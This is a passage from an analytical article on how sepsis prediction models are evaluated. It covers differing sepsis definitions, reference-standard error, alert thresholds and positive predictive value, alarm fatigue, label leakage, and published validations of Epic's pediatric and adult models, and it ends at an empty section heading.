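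Studies also commonly identify sepsis from billing codes, which coders assign to a hospital stay so that the hospital can charge for it. A study can look for the codes for sepsis itself or combine codes for its parts. *National estimates of emergency department visits for pediatric severe sepsis* (Singhal, Allen and colleagues, 2013) counted a child as a case if the visit had either an infection code or a fever at triage, and either an organ failure code or low blood pressure at triage.

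Diagnosis codes omit many real cases of sepsis. *Sensitivity of ICD coding for sepsis in children* checked the codes for 998 hospital admissions in which a blood culture had proved the infection, and found that only 596 (60%) were coded as sepsis. The children in those admissions had a median age of about three months, compared with two and a half years for the others. A list of cases built from codes would therefore overrepresent babies, which would distort the result for any model that works better at some ages than at others.

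Hospitals have mixed these methods even within one project. In *A Quality Improvement Collaborative for Pediatric Sepsis*, seven US hospitals pooled data on sepsis patients they had identified by methods that included the 2005 definition, billing codes, the use of a sepsis order set and the firing of an alert. Such data may be good enough for tracking how fast staff give antibiotics, but it is useless for judging an alert, because any alert has a sensitivity of 100% when tested against a list of its own alerts.

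### The Pediatric Sepsis Event

The national estimate of about 18,000 cases a year uses a newer definition, the Pediatric Sepsis Event. It adapts the Phoenix thresholds to data that hospitals routinely record, so a computer can apply it to millions of stays without anyone reading the charts. When researchers checked it against physicians' reviews of 581 high-risk stays at three hospitals, it had a sensitivity of 69.9% and a specificity of 93.1%, according to HealthDay's *EHR-Based Definition of Pediatric Sepsis Demonstrates Strong Validity* (2026). Billing codes had a lower sensitivity and a similar specificity.

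Those figures are good for national counts, where missed cases and false ones partly cancel out. They cause more trouble when the rule is the reference standard for a model. Suppose physicians judge that 100 of 1,000 high-risk children have sepsis. At the reported rates, the rule would identify 70 of those 100 and about 62 of the other 900. A perfect model that flagged exactly the 100 would flag only 70 of the 132 children the rule identified, so its measured sensitivity would be 53%. Errors in the reference standard can therefore make a good model look mediocre. The effect would be different in an ordinary emergency department, where sepsis is much rarer but most healthy children are also much easier to rule out.

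### How far the definitions disagree

The longest-standing disagreement is between doctors' diagnoses and written criteria. Abdulrahman and colleagues report on a study of 6,925 children in 128 intensive care units in 26 countries. Doctors diagnosed severe sepsis in 438 of the children, and the 2005 criteria identified 569, with 301 children in both groups. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.57. The overlap varied from 31% to 85% between regions of the world, and the study could not establish why. An alert that matched the doctors' judgment in every case would have had a sensitivity of 53% when measured against the 2005 criteria.

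The 2005 and 2024 criteria agree even less. *Comparison of 2005 and 2024 diagnostic criteria for early identification* followed 240 children in a Chinese intensive care unit who had sepsis by the 2005 criteria. Only 80 of them also had it by the 2024 Phoenix criteria, and the review gives a kappa of 0.161. The number with septic shock fell from 86 under the 2005 criteria to 49 under Phoenix. Because every child in the study met the 2005 criteria, it could not show how many children meet only the Phoenix criteria.

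The gap between meeting the Phoenix criteria and being treated for sepsis is even wider. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* (Long, Borland and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 6,232 children admitted with suspected sepsis through 11 emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand. All had received antibiotics by injection or infusion, and all had either an admission diagnosis of sepsis or a rapid dose of fluid. Only 306 (4.9%) met the Phoenix criteria. An alert that fired for exactly those 306 children would have a sensitivity of 100% if sepsis were defined by the Phoenix criteria, but 4.9% if it were defined by the study's entry criteria.

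At least 774 of the children in the other 95% must have gone to intensive care, since 1,080 children in the study did. Of the 60 children who died in the hospital, 27 had not met the criteria. Long and colleagues point out that some children deteriorated after the 24-hour scoring window and that others died of something besides sepsis. Missing tests may also have contributed, since more than 85% of the children had incomplete clotting data. The score still predicted death about as well as it had in the original data. Of the children who died, 55.0% had met the criteria, compared with 56.5% originally. Phoenix consistently identifies a small group at high risk, but many seriously ill children fall outside it.

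Changing the definition does not always matter this much. Another study in the review tested a checklist in 12 Australian emergency departments. The checklist's AUROC was 0.80 for sepsis as judged by senior doctors, and 0.84 for both organ failure and septic shock. It ranked children about equally well for all three, although the number of cases fell from 523 for sepsis to 146 for shock.

### A standard that was not built for screening

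Schlapbach and colleagues warn that the Phoenix criteria "were not designed for screening children at risk for developing sepsis" or for early recognition. By the time a child has 2 points, organs are already failing, so a hospital that used the score to trigger alerts would often alert clinicians late. Researchers can still use Phoenix to decide afterward who had sepsis, since the task force intended the criteria for research and for comparing hospitals.

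The Phoenix definition requires organ failure, so an alert counts as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents organ failure. Abdulrahman and colleagues argue that an alert before organ failure may instead be a useful early warning.

The argument is sound, but a vendor could use it to excuse any number of false alarms. One check is whether the falsely flagged children are sicker than the rest. In the study of an intensive care model that Joseph and Kaplan discuss, children with a false positive were three times as likely to die in the hospital as the study's patients overall. If the falsely flagged children in an emergency department mostly went home and stayed well, it would be much harder to defend calling their alerts early warnings.

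### One adult model, three definitions

The clearest test of how much the definition matters comes from adults. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's adult model silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024. They then judged the same scores by three definitions:

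- **Sepsis-3**, the definition common in research, combines suspected infection with a rise of at least 2 points on an adult organ failure score. The model had learned from about 250,000 local patient visits labeled this way.
- **SEP-1**, which Medicare uses for hospital quality reports, combines infection, SIRS and organ failure.
- **Adult Sepsis Event**, a surveillance rule from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure at around the same time.

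| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in 198,494 visits | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Cases in 135,163 emergency visits without admission | 374 | 44 | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

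How well the model appears to perform depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that it performed best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, and its precision was highest there. But precision rises when a definition yields more cases. The area under the precision-recall curve was about 8 times what random guessing would give for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. By that comparison, and by AUROC, the model did best on SEP-1, which it wasn't trained on. This is probably because SEP-1 requires both SIRS and organ failure, so its cases are few and easy to spot.

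Emergency visits without admission matter most for children, because most children who visit an emergency department go home. Among the adults sent home, 374 cases met the Sepsis-3 definition and 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition. A patient who leaves after a few hours can rarely meet a definition that requires sustained treatment. If staff send home a child with early sepsis, a similar definition would probably leave that child out of the test.

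The definition also determines when sepsis is counted as starting. Under one rule it began at the first culture or antibiotic, and under another at the first organ failure, so the same alert could be hours early or too late depending on the rule.

### Training on one list and testing on another

A model learns the definition of sepsis used to label its training cases. If the labels follow the 2005 criteria, fever and a fast pulse will earn high scores. If they follow Phoenix, signs of failing organs will count for more. Training on a strict definition and testing on a broad one tends to produce missed cases, while the reverse tends to produce false alarms. In the Chinese study, 240 children met the 2005 criteria, and 80 of them also met Phoenix. A model that had learned Phoenix perfectly would flag only those 80, so its sensitivity under the 2005 criteria would be one third. A model that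 had learned the 2005 criteria perfectly would flag all 240, including the 80 Phoenix cases, but the other 160 alerts would count as false alarms under Phoenix.

The definition of sepsis may have affected the measured performance of Epic's first adult model, which was trained on billing codes. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, and another that used a definition based on SEP-1 and found 0.63. The studies took place at different hospitals, so the definition may explain only part of the difference.

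Using the same definition for training and test labels can also mislead. The early warning tool from the California children's hospital had an AUROC of 0.99 for severe sepsis, but both sets of labels came from diagnosis codes, so the result shows that the tool can predict which children will get the code. In the intensive care model above, both sets of labels came from Phoenix, and the strongest input was another organ failure score, so the model was partly using one measure of organ failure to predict another. The Children's Hospital Association cautions that some inputs to the emergency department models in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* may reflect a clinician's judgment as well as the child's condition. If a doctor's suspicion affects both the inputs and the label, a model can score well by detecting that suspicion.

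A points tool has no training labels, but its designers still chose its signs with some idea of sepsis in mind. The Nationwide Children's tool predates the Phoenix criteria by more than five years, and two of its signs, high fever and a fast pulse, are central to the 2005 rule but earn no Phoenix points. If a hospital judged such a tool by Phoenix, some of the missed cases would result from the change of definition.

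Researchers can measure this effect easily, because the software stores its scores and a team can compare them with several case lists, as Dutta and colleagues did. Without such a comparison, a sensitivity of one third is hard to interpret. Many of the children missed under the 2005 criteria might have been only mildly ill, whereas every child missed under the Phoenix criteria had signs of organ failure. A better match between definitions would not make the Phoenix misses less serious.

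## Missed cases against false alarms

Whichever definition of sepsis a hospital uses, it has to choose a threshold, which sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. This tradeoff is unusually harsh in children's emergency departments because sepsis is so rare there.

### The arithmetic of a rare disease

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and prevalence (p), the share of visits that involve sepsis. The model correctly flags a share Se × p of all visits and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). So

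positive predictive value = (Se × p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)].

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* reported a sepsis prevalence of 0.34% in its later period, or 340 cases per 100,000 visits. A model with a sensitivity of 33%, about what the October 2026 study found for Epic's model, would catch about 112 of those cases. If we assume a specificity of 99%, it would also raise about 997 false alarms in the other 99,660 visits. Its positive predictive value would be 112 / (112 + 997), or about 10%.

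A good research model achieved a positive likelihood ratio of 4.7 while catching 90% of cases. If the hospital's model performed as well at that sensitivity, its false alarm rate would be 0.90 / 4.7, or about 19%.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% (assumed) | 81% |
| Sepsis cases found, of 340 | 112 | 306 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 228 | 34 |
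| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 19,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 1.6% |
| Flagged children a day, if the visits span a year | 3 | 53 |

The lenient threshold finds 194 more children with sepsis and adds about 18,000 false alarms, or 93 for each extra case.

If the specificity were 98% instead of the assumed 99%, the strict threshold would raise about 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 5%. The specificity of Epic's software may be closer to 98%. At Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, the Epic tool caught a similar share of cases at a score of 7, and its figures imply a specificity of about 98% at that score if sepsis was as common there as in this example.

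The same formula is easier to use when written with odds. The odds that a flagged child has sepsis equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio. Before the flag, the odds are 340 to 99,660, or 1 to 293. For half of all alerts to be right, a flag would have to be 293 times as likely in a child with sepsis as in a child without it. A model with 90% sensitivity could then wrongly flag only 0.3% of the children without sepsis.

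Adult wards get far fewer false alerts for each true one because sepsis is more common there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospitalizations, mostly of adults, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and raised six false alerts for every true one. With the same sensitivity and specificity among the 100,000 children above, it would raise about 59 false alerts for every true one.

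### The price of one more case

Atlanta's figures show how quickly false alarms would have increased with each step down from its threshold of 8, which averages don't show.

| Lowering the threshold | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 7 | 55 | 1,598 | 29 |
| From 7 to 6 | 28 | 1,581 | 56 |
| From 6 to 3 | 114 | 23,891 | 210 |
| From 3 to 1 | 34 | 40,175 | 1,182 |

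A hospital that would accept 50 false alarms to catch one more child with sepsis should set the model's alert threshold at 7, and one that would accept 100 should set it at 6. Very few hospitals would set it as low as 1.

By choosing a threshold of 8, Atlanta in effect decided that 29 false alarms were too many for catching one more case. That choice is easier to defend because staff had probably already recognized some of the 55 children. If they had recognized half, there would have been 58 false alarms for each child they had not already recognized. But a huddle takes minutes and a missed case of septic shock can kill a child, so a hospital could reasonably have chosen 6 or 7. The right threshold depends on the response to an alert. A hospital can accept many more false alarms if a nurse only goes back to look at the child than if the alert leads to blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

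### The PECARN models

A better model catches each additional case with fewer false alarms. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* reports the largest attempt to build one for emergency departments, by the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN). The researchers used more than 2.3 million visits to five US health systems, training the models on visits from January 2016 to February 2020 and testing them on visits from 2021 and 2022. The sites were five specialist academic emergency departments and three affiliated community ones, according to *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, an appraisal on the children's medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles.

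The models use data from the first four hours of a visit to estimate whether a child with suspected infection will meet the Phoenix criteria or die within 48 hours of arrival. The inputs include triage category, age-adjusted vital signs, oxygen saturation, chronic conditions and recent emergency visits. Sepsis followed in 0.35% of the training visits and 0.37% of the test visits.

Ridge regression ranked the test visits nearly as well as gradient tree boosting, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.94. The boosted trees had a specificity of 80.7% with the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, according to PECARN. Dividing 0.90 by the false alarm rate of 0.193 gives the likelihood ratio of about 4.7 used in the example above. One flagged child in 59 developed sepsis. Over the 719,298 test visits, these rates amount to roughly 2,400 cases found, 270 missed and 138,000 false alarms.

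In Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children enable preemptive care* (2025), Elizabeth Alpern, the study's first author, says the models find children who will develop sepsis "without overidentifying those who are not at risk." That is hard to reconcile with false alarms for nearly a fifth of the children who did not develop it. The claim is more reasonable if a flag only prompts a second look, as Alpern described to the Children's Hospital Association. Staff might watch a flagged child longer, delay discharge or give antibiotics earlier, but would not automatically start a full sepsis response.

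The researchers chose PECARN's 90% sensitivity and then measured how many false alarms came with it, so that figure is not directly comparable with the one third for Epic's model. Almost any model can reach 90% if the threshold is low enough, although the Atlanta tool is an exception because 14% of the children with sepsis there scored 0. It is fairer to compare the number of false alarms for a given share of cases found. The Atlanta tool raised 103 false alarms for each case it found at a sensitivity of 76%, while the PECARN model raised 58 at 90%. This suggests that the PECARN model is considerably better at ranking children by risk, although the patients and the case lists were different.

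The PECARN models and Epic's alert are also meant for different groups of children. The PECARN study excluded every child who already met the sepsis criteria within four hours or before leaving the department, whichever came first. Epic's alert is supposed to catch those children too. The children who remained in the study were less ill. About 2.2% of the children with sepsis in the PECARN data died, compared with 7.1% in the US data behind the Phoenix criteria. Children who look well for four hours are probably harder to identify than children who arrive with failing organs, so the PECARN result may understate how well the models could perform on all children, but the study can't show this because it excluded the sickest.

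The researchers also tested the models only on past records from the same five health systems that supplied the training data. Don't Forget the Bubbles points out that a missing oxygen reading may signal that the child was breathing comfortably. That clue would disappear in a hospital where nurses measure every child's oxygen. The triage category, another input, reflects a nurse's judgment, but the models did about as well without it, so their predictions probably don't just repeat that judgment.

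### Better figures from other models

The triage model from the California children's hospital is far more accurate in its published results. Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues report that it caught 84.5% of severe sepsis cases with a specificity of 99.0%, and that one flagged child in 16 (6.3%) had severe sepsis. At a stricter threshold, the sensitivity was 71.1% and the specificity 99.5%. Over all 537,837 visits, the stricter threshold would avoid about 2,700 false alarms but miss about 40 more of the 295 cases, or about 68 false alarms avoided for each additional case missed.

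The 6.3% looks too high. Severe sepsis occurred in 0.055% of visits, and at that prevalence the formula gives about 4%, or one child in 23.

The model's accuracy is also open to doubt. Among the children with severe sepsis in the training half of the data, 41% had previously been diagnosed with sepsis, and 59% had received carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics, in the previous six months, compared with 1.4% of other children. Previously healthy children have no such history, so much of the model's success may come from picking out chronically ill children, about whom staff would be cautious anyway.

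A history of intravenous drugs, another of the 12 strongest inputs, is more troubling. It was meant to cover the six months before the visit. Of 568 children with non-severe sepsis, 104 were new patients with no history in the record, yet 567 were recorded as having received intravenous drugs. This is hard to explain unless the input included drugs that staff gave during the visit. If it did, the model was partly detecting treatment that had already begun, and it would do worse at triage, before treatment starts.

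Some of the model's false alarms were still useful. Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues found that many of the wrongly flagged children were seriously ill with something else, and some needed intensive care. They also ranked warnings of severe sepsis above warnings of death because they expected triage staff to notice a child close to death.

Abdulrahman and colleagues give results for other emergency department tools in their systematic review. The PECARN and California models are included here for comparison.

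| Tool | What counted as a case | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN boosted trees | Phoenix sepsis or death within 48 hours | 0.37% | 90% | 80.7% | 1.7% |
| California triage model | Severe sepsis, from diagnosis codes | 0.05% | 84.5% | 99.0% | 6.3% reported, about 4% recalculated |
| Continuous alert, one US department | Shock with low blood pressure within 24 hours | 0.37% | 73–74% | 93–94% | 4.1% |
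| Refined screening rules, one US department | Severe sepsis, from chart review | 0.5% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 48.7% |
| Electronic screen, two UK departments | Sepsis, from treatment and final diagnosis | 0.45% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 2.9% |

The refined screening rules cut false positives from 217 to 39 by suppressing unnecessary alerts, while the number of missed cases stayed at one. Raising a threshold can also reduce false alarms, but it always puts some true cases at risk. However, there were only 38 cases, the designers had refined the rules extensively, and nobody tested them at another hospital. The median time to an alert was 11.1 hours. By then a chart holds much more information than it does at triage, and most children who visit an emergency department have gone home.

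The test of the continuous alert was much larger, covering 111,327 visits and 414 cases of shock. The alert missed about a quarter of those cases, even though shock with low blood pressure is the most visible form of sepsis. Its performance barely changed when the pandemic altered the mix of patients.

Setting a model to catch every sepsis case causes many false alarms, even among very sick children. The review includes a German intensive care model designed to distinguish sepsis from inflammation without infection. At the threshold that caught every sepsis case, it correctly ruled out sepsis in only 28% of the other episodes.

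Hospitals can also use two thresholds. The Lurie Children's team that built an alert for ordinary wards gave it a lower "Aware" level, which notifies staff of the risk, and a higher "Alert" level, which calls someone to the bedside. The team used data from 55,980 hospital stays with 793 episodes of sepsis (1.4%), then ran the model silently through 2019. In that test, the lower level caught every case, and one in seven alerts at the higher level was right. The design limits interruptions to the children most likely to have sepsis while keeping staff aware of the others. It would be harder to copy in an emergency department. With the same likelihood ratio and a prevalence of 0.34%, only about one in 27 high-level alerts would be right, and the lower level would cover far more children than staff could keep track of.

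### Adding a nurse's or doctor's judgment

Adding a second source of information can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, whereas changing a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. The clearest example is the electronic screen in the two UK departments, which staff had to complete before a clinician assessed the child. Among 19,912 children, 90 had sepsis. The screen alone caught 78 of them and raised about 2,580 false alarms. With the clinicians' assessments added, staff identified 81 of the 90 and false alarms fell to about 110, so the positive predictive value rose from 2.9% to 42%. Raising the screen's threshold could also have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught more cases and might have missed some.

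That result is somewhat inflated because the case list depended partly on which children doctors treated for sepsis. Abdulrahman and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias for this reason. Still, only a large bias could account for a 96% fall in false alarms.

Another study in the review seems to support the opposite conclusion. In two Australian emergency departments, researchers asked parents, nurses and doctors how concerned they were around the time of triage, then compared the answers with an independent review of who had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.53 for parents, 0.57 for nurses and 0.63 for doctors. Adding their concern to a model based on clinical findings made no material difference.

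The two results are compatible. The Australian study included only children whom staff had already screened for sepsis, which is why 118 of the 492 (24%) had it. Clinicians had already used their judgment to decide whom to screen, so the study tested the harder task of telling apart children who all looked worrying. It also measured clinicians' first impressions, while the UK clinicians made a full assessment, so a doctor's unease at triage may add little to a score even though an examination can add a lot.

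Checklists fall in between. At a sensitivity of 90%, the checklist from 12 Australian departments had a specificity of 51%, well below the PECARN model's 80.7%. The checklist's test was harder, though, because 15% of the children had sepsis and the study did not include the healthiest visitors.

People also miss cases. At a US children's emergency department with five satellite sites, staff started a sepsis pathway when they suspected the illness. The pathway missed 203 of the 3,843 patients in the registry, and staff took a median of 116 minutes to recognize sepsis in those 203. None of these studies tested Epic's model against nurses and doctors on the same children, which is the comparison a hospital would most want before buying it.

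### Alarm fatigue

Staff who keep getting false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. Because of this *alarm fatigue*, a lower threshold can help fewer children. In the worked example, if staff answer every alert at the strict threshold, they check 33% of the children with sepsis. The lenient threshold flags 90%, but if staff answer only a third of the alerts, they check just 30%. The lenient threshold leads staff to check more children with sepsis only if they answer more than about 37% of its alerts.

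The calculation assumes that staff ignore alerts at random. In practice, they would ignore alerts for children who look well, which would usually do no harm but would miss some cases of early sepsis.

Workload alone could push staff below the break-even point. If each flagged child takes five minutes to check, a department would spend about 15 minutes a day on checks at the strict threshold and nearly four and a half hours at the lenient one. Those figures count each child once, but a model that rescores patients throughout a visit can alert for the same child several times. Wong and colleagues, who found a high alert burden with Epic's second model for adults, advise hospitals to adopt ways of silencing alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with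 1.7–2.9% later, so most of the interruptions would come while staff were still assessing new patients.

One way to keep false alerts manageable is to start with how many staff will tolerate. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* tested an alert designed to catch 80% of cases within an hour of admission to the emergency department, with at most 15 false alerts a day. Across 93,733 visits in 2009 and 2010, it caught 76.4% of cases, short of the target, and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other patients, or about ten a day, which was within the limit. A charge nurse can also judge a daily limit more easily than a specificity of 95.3%.

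Researchers can mostly only guess how much alarm fatigue a pediatric sepsis alert causes. PECARN and the Children's Hospital Association both warn of it, but about models that no department has yet used on patients. The Colorado trial offers some evidence from practice. Abdulrahman and colleagues report that about 12% of its alerts were correct, close to the 10% in the strict column of the worked example. The departments kept the alert, so staff will apparently tolerate one that is wrong about seven times out of eight if it fires rarely.

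## When the alert comes, and what tests of Epic's adult models showed

A correct alert does little good if it comes after staff have begun to treat the patient for sepsis. Take an invented case:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A patient arrives with a fever |
| 16:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics |
| 16:20 | The score passes the threshold and an alert appears |
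| 18:00 | The patient's organs begin to fail, which meets the definition of sepsis |

*Lead time* is the interval between an alert and the event that the model predicts. If researchers measure it to the onset of sepsis, this alert had a lead time of 100 minutes and counts as a success, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis for 20 minutes when the alert appeared.

The doctor's orders may even have caused the alert. In past records, patients with an order for a blood culture or antibiotics go on to have sepsis far more often than other patients, so a model trained on those records weights the orders heavily if they are among its inputs. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because part of the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it. Removing the orders doesn't fully solve the problem, because other inputs can also reflect clinicians' suspicions. A lactate result exists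 only because somebody ordered the test, and nurses tend to check vital signs more often when a patient worries them.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that clinicians often start testing or treatment before a patient meets the definition of sepsis. In 84.8% of 3,766 hospitalizations with sepsis at the University of Michigan, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by then. The first order was for a lactate test 47% of the time, antibiotics 24% and a blood culture 20%. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the definition.

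Many clinicians would start treatment earlier still. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions of real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition behind Epic's second adult model. By that standard, an alert four hours before onset is three hours late. The real gap is probably smaller, since every case in the survey was sepsis and the clinicians had no other patients waiting. Even so, an alert a few hours before onset may come too late to help.

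### The first adult model

Epic released its first sepsis model for adults in 2018. It adds up weighted inputs, including antibiotics, and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Its training encouraged leakage too. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis, and had little chance to learn from cases they overlooked.

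The best-known test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospitalizations of adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%).

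The model caught the other 843 sepsis cases, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while flagging the same share of patients at random would have caught about 18%. Its positive likelihood ratio was only about 1.9.

The researchers also found that only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 38 patients in total for each one whom an alert might have helped. The 183 are 7% of all the patients with sepsis. Jercich mistakenly wrote that the model identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed.

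Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital must do before it uses the model. In the statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the threshold was low, appropriate for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending doctors and nurses. It also said the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognize, and that in real use it would probably have identified the 183 patients.

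The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and no choice of threshold changes an AUROC of 0.63. There was also a reason to set it at 6. According to Kamran and colleagues, the hospital's operations committee had chosen that threshold for its own alerts, and Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8. The point about the 183 patients is fairer, since finding even a few overlooked cases may be worth many checks. But it holds only if staff would have acted on those alerts amid several thousand others. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

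### The same scores with three cutoffs

Kamran and colleagues showed how much that timing matters. They tested the first model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
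| Only those before the definition and before any sign of treatment or testing | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The excellent result in the first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. When the researchers used blood cultures alone as the sign of suspicion, the AUROC was 0.53. With fluids alone, it was 0.61, almost the same as in the middle row. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion," according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

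Leakage explains only part of the drop, because early prediction is also harder. The median record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, so perhaps two fifths of Epic's drop came from its greater reliance on what clinicians were doing.

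The last row may also slightly understate the model's performance. Each patient's result was their highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition about five hours after admission, and the first order usually came earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and all their scores counted if nobody ordered a test or treatment. A patient with three days of scores has many more chances to reach a high one, which lowers the AUROC and may be why it was below 0.5. Even so, the model gave little early warning, because it caught only one case in five before staff acted.

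Other hospitals had different results with the same software. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, and Wong and colleagues list that test among several in which the first model performed poorly. In 2023, researchers used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to look for the source of the variation. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely reason is that sepsis stands out less among people who are already very ill. These factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

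Evidence that the first model's alerts helped patients is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44%, but they warn that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis and that staff may have begun to diagnose milder cases.

### Version 2 in four health systems

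Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, and a health system can retrain it on its own patients, so the local tuning that Epic spoke of in 2021 is now part of the product. Its labels use Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, but they still depend on clinicians' decisions, because Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify by the cultures and antibiotics that clinicians order. Dutta and colleagues also list medications and procedures among the model's inputs.

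Wong and colleagues ran the largest test of the new version, covering 227,091 encounters in four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had retrained the model and were using it for live alerts. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
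| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores for each one with sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
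| Median lead time before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

When set to catch 60% of cases, the model raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. The two systems with the weaker results contributed only large academic referral centers, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often begins after admission. That agrees with the finding from the nine hospitals. The researchers found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

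The alert burden was high everywhere. For each high score followed by sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with or silence 20 to 34 others. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one substantially reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still wrong.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and version 2 did better than the old model at every site and every threshold. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Its AUROC in 2021 was 0.63, but comparing that with the new model's 0.92 overstates how much the software improved, because part of the difference comes from the patients and the definition of sepsis.

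The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. They then excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If the excluded patients count as missed, the sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. Staff probably recognized many of these patients on sight, but a hospital can expect the software to catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

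### Whether version 2 is early enough

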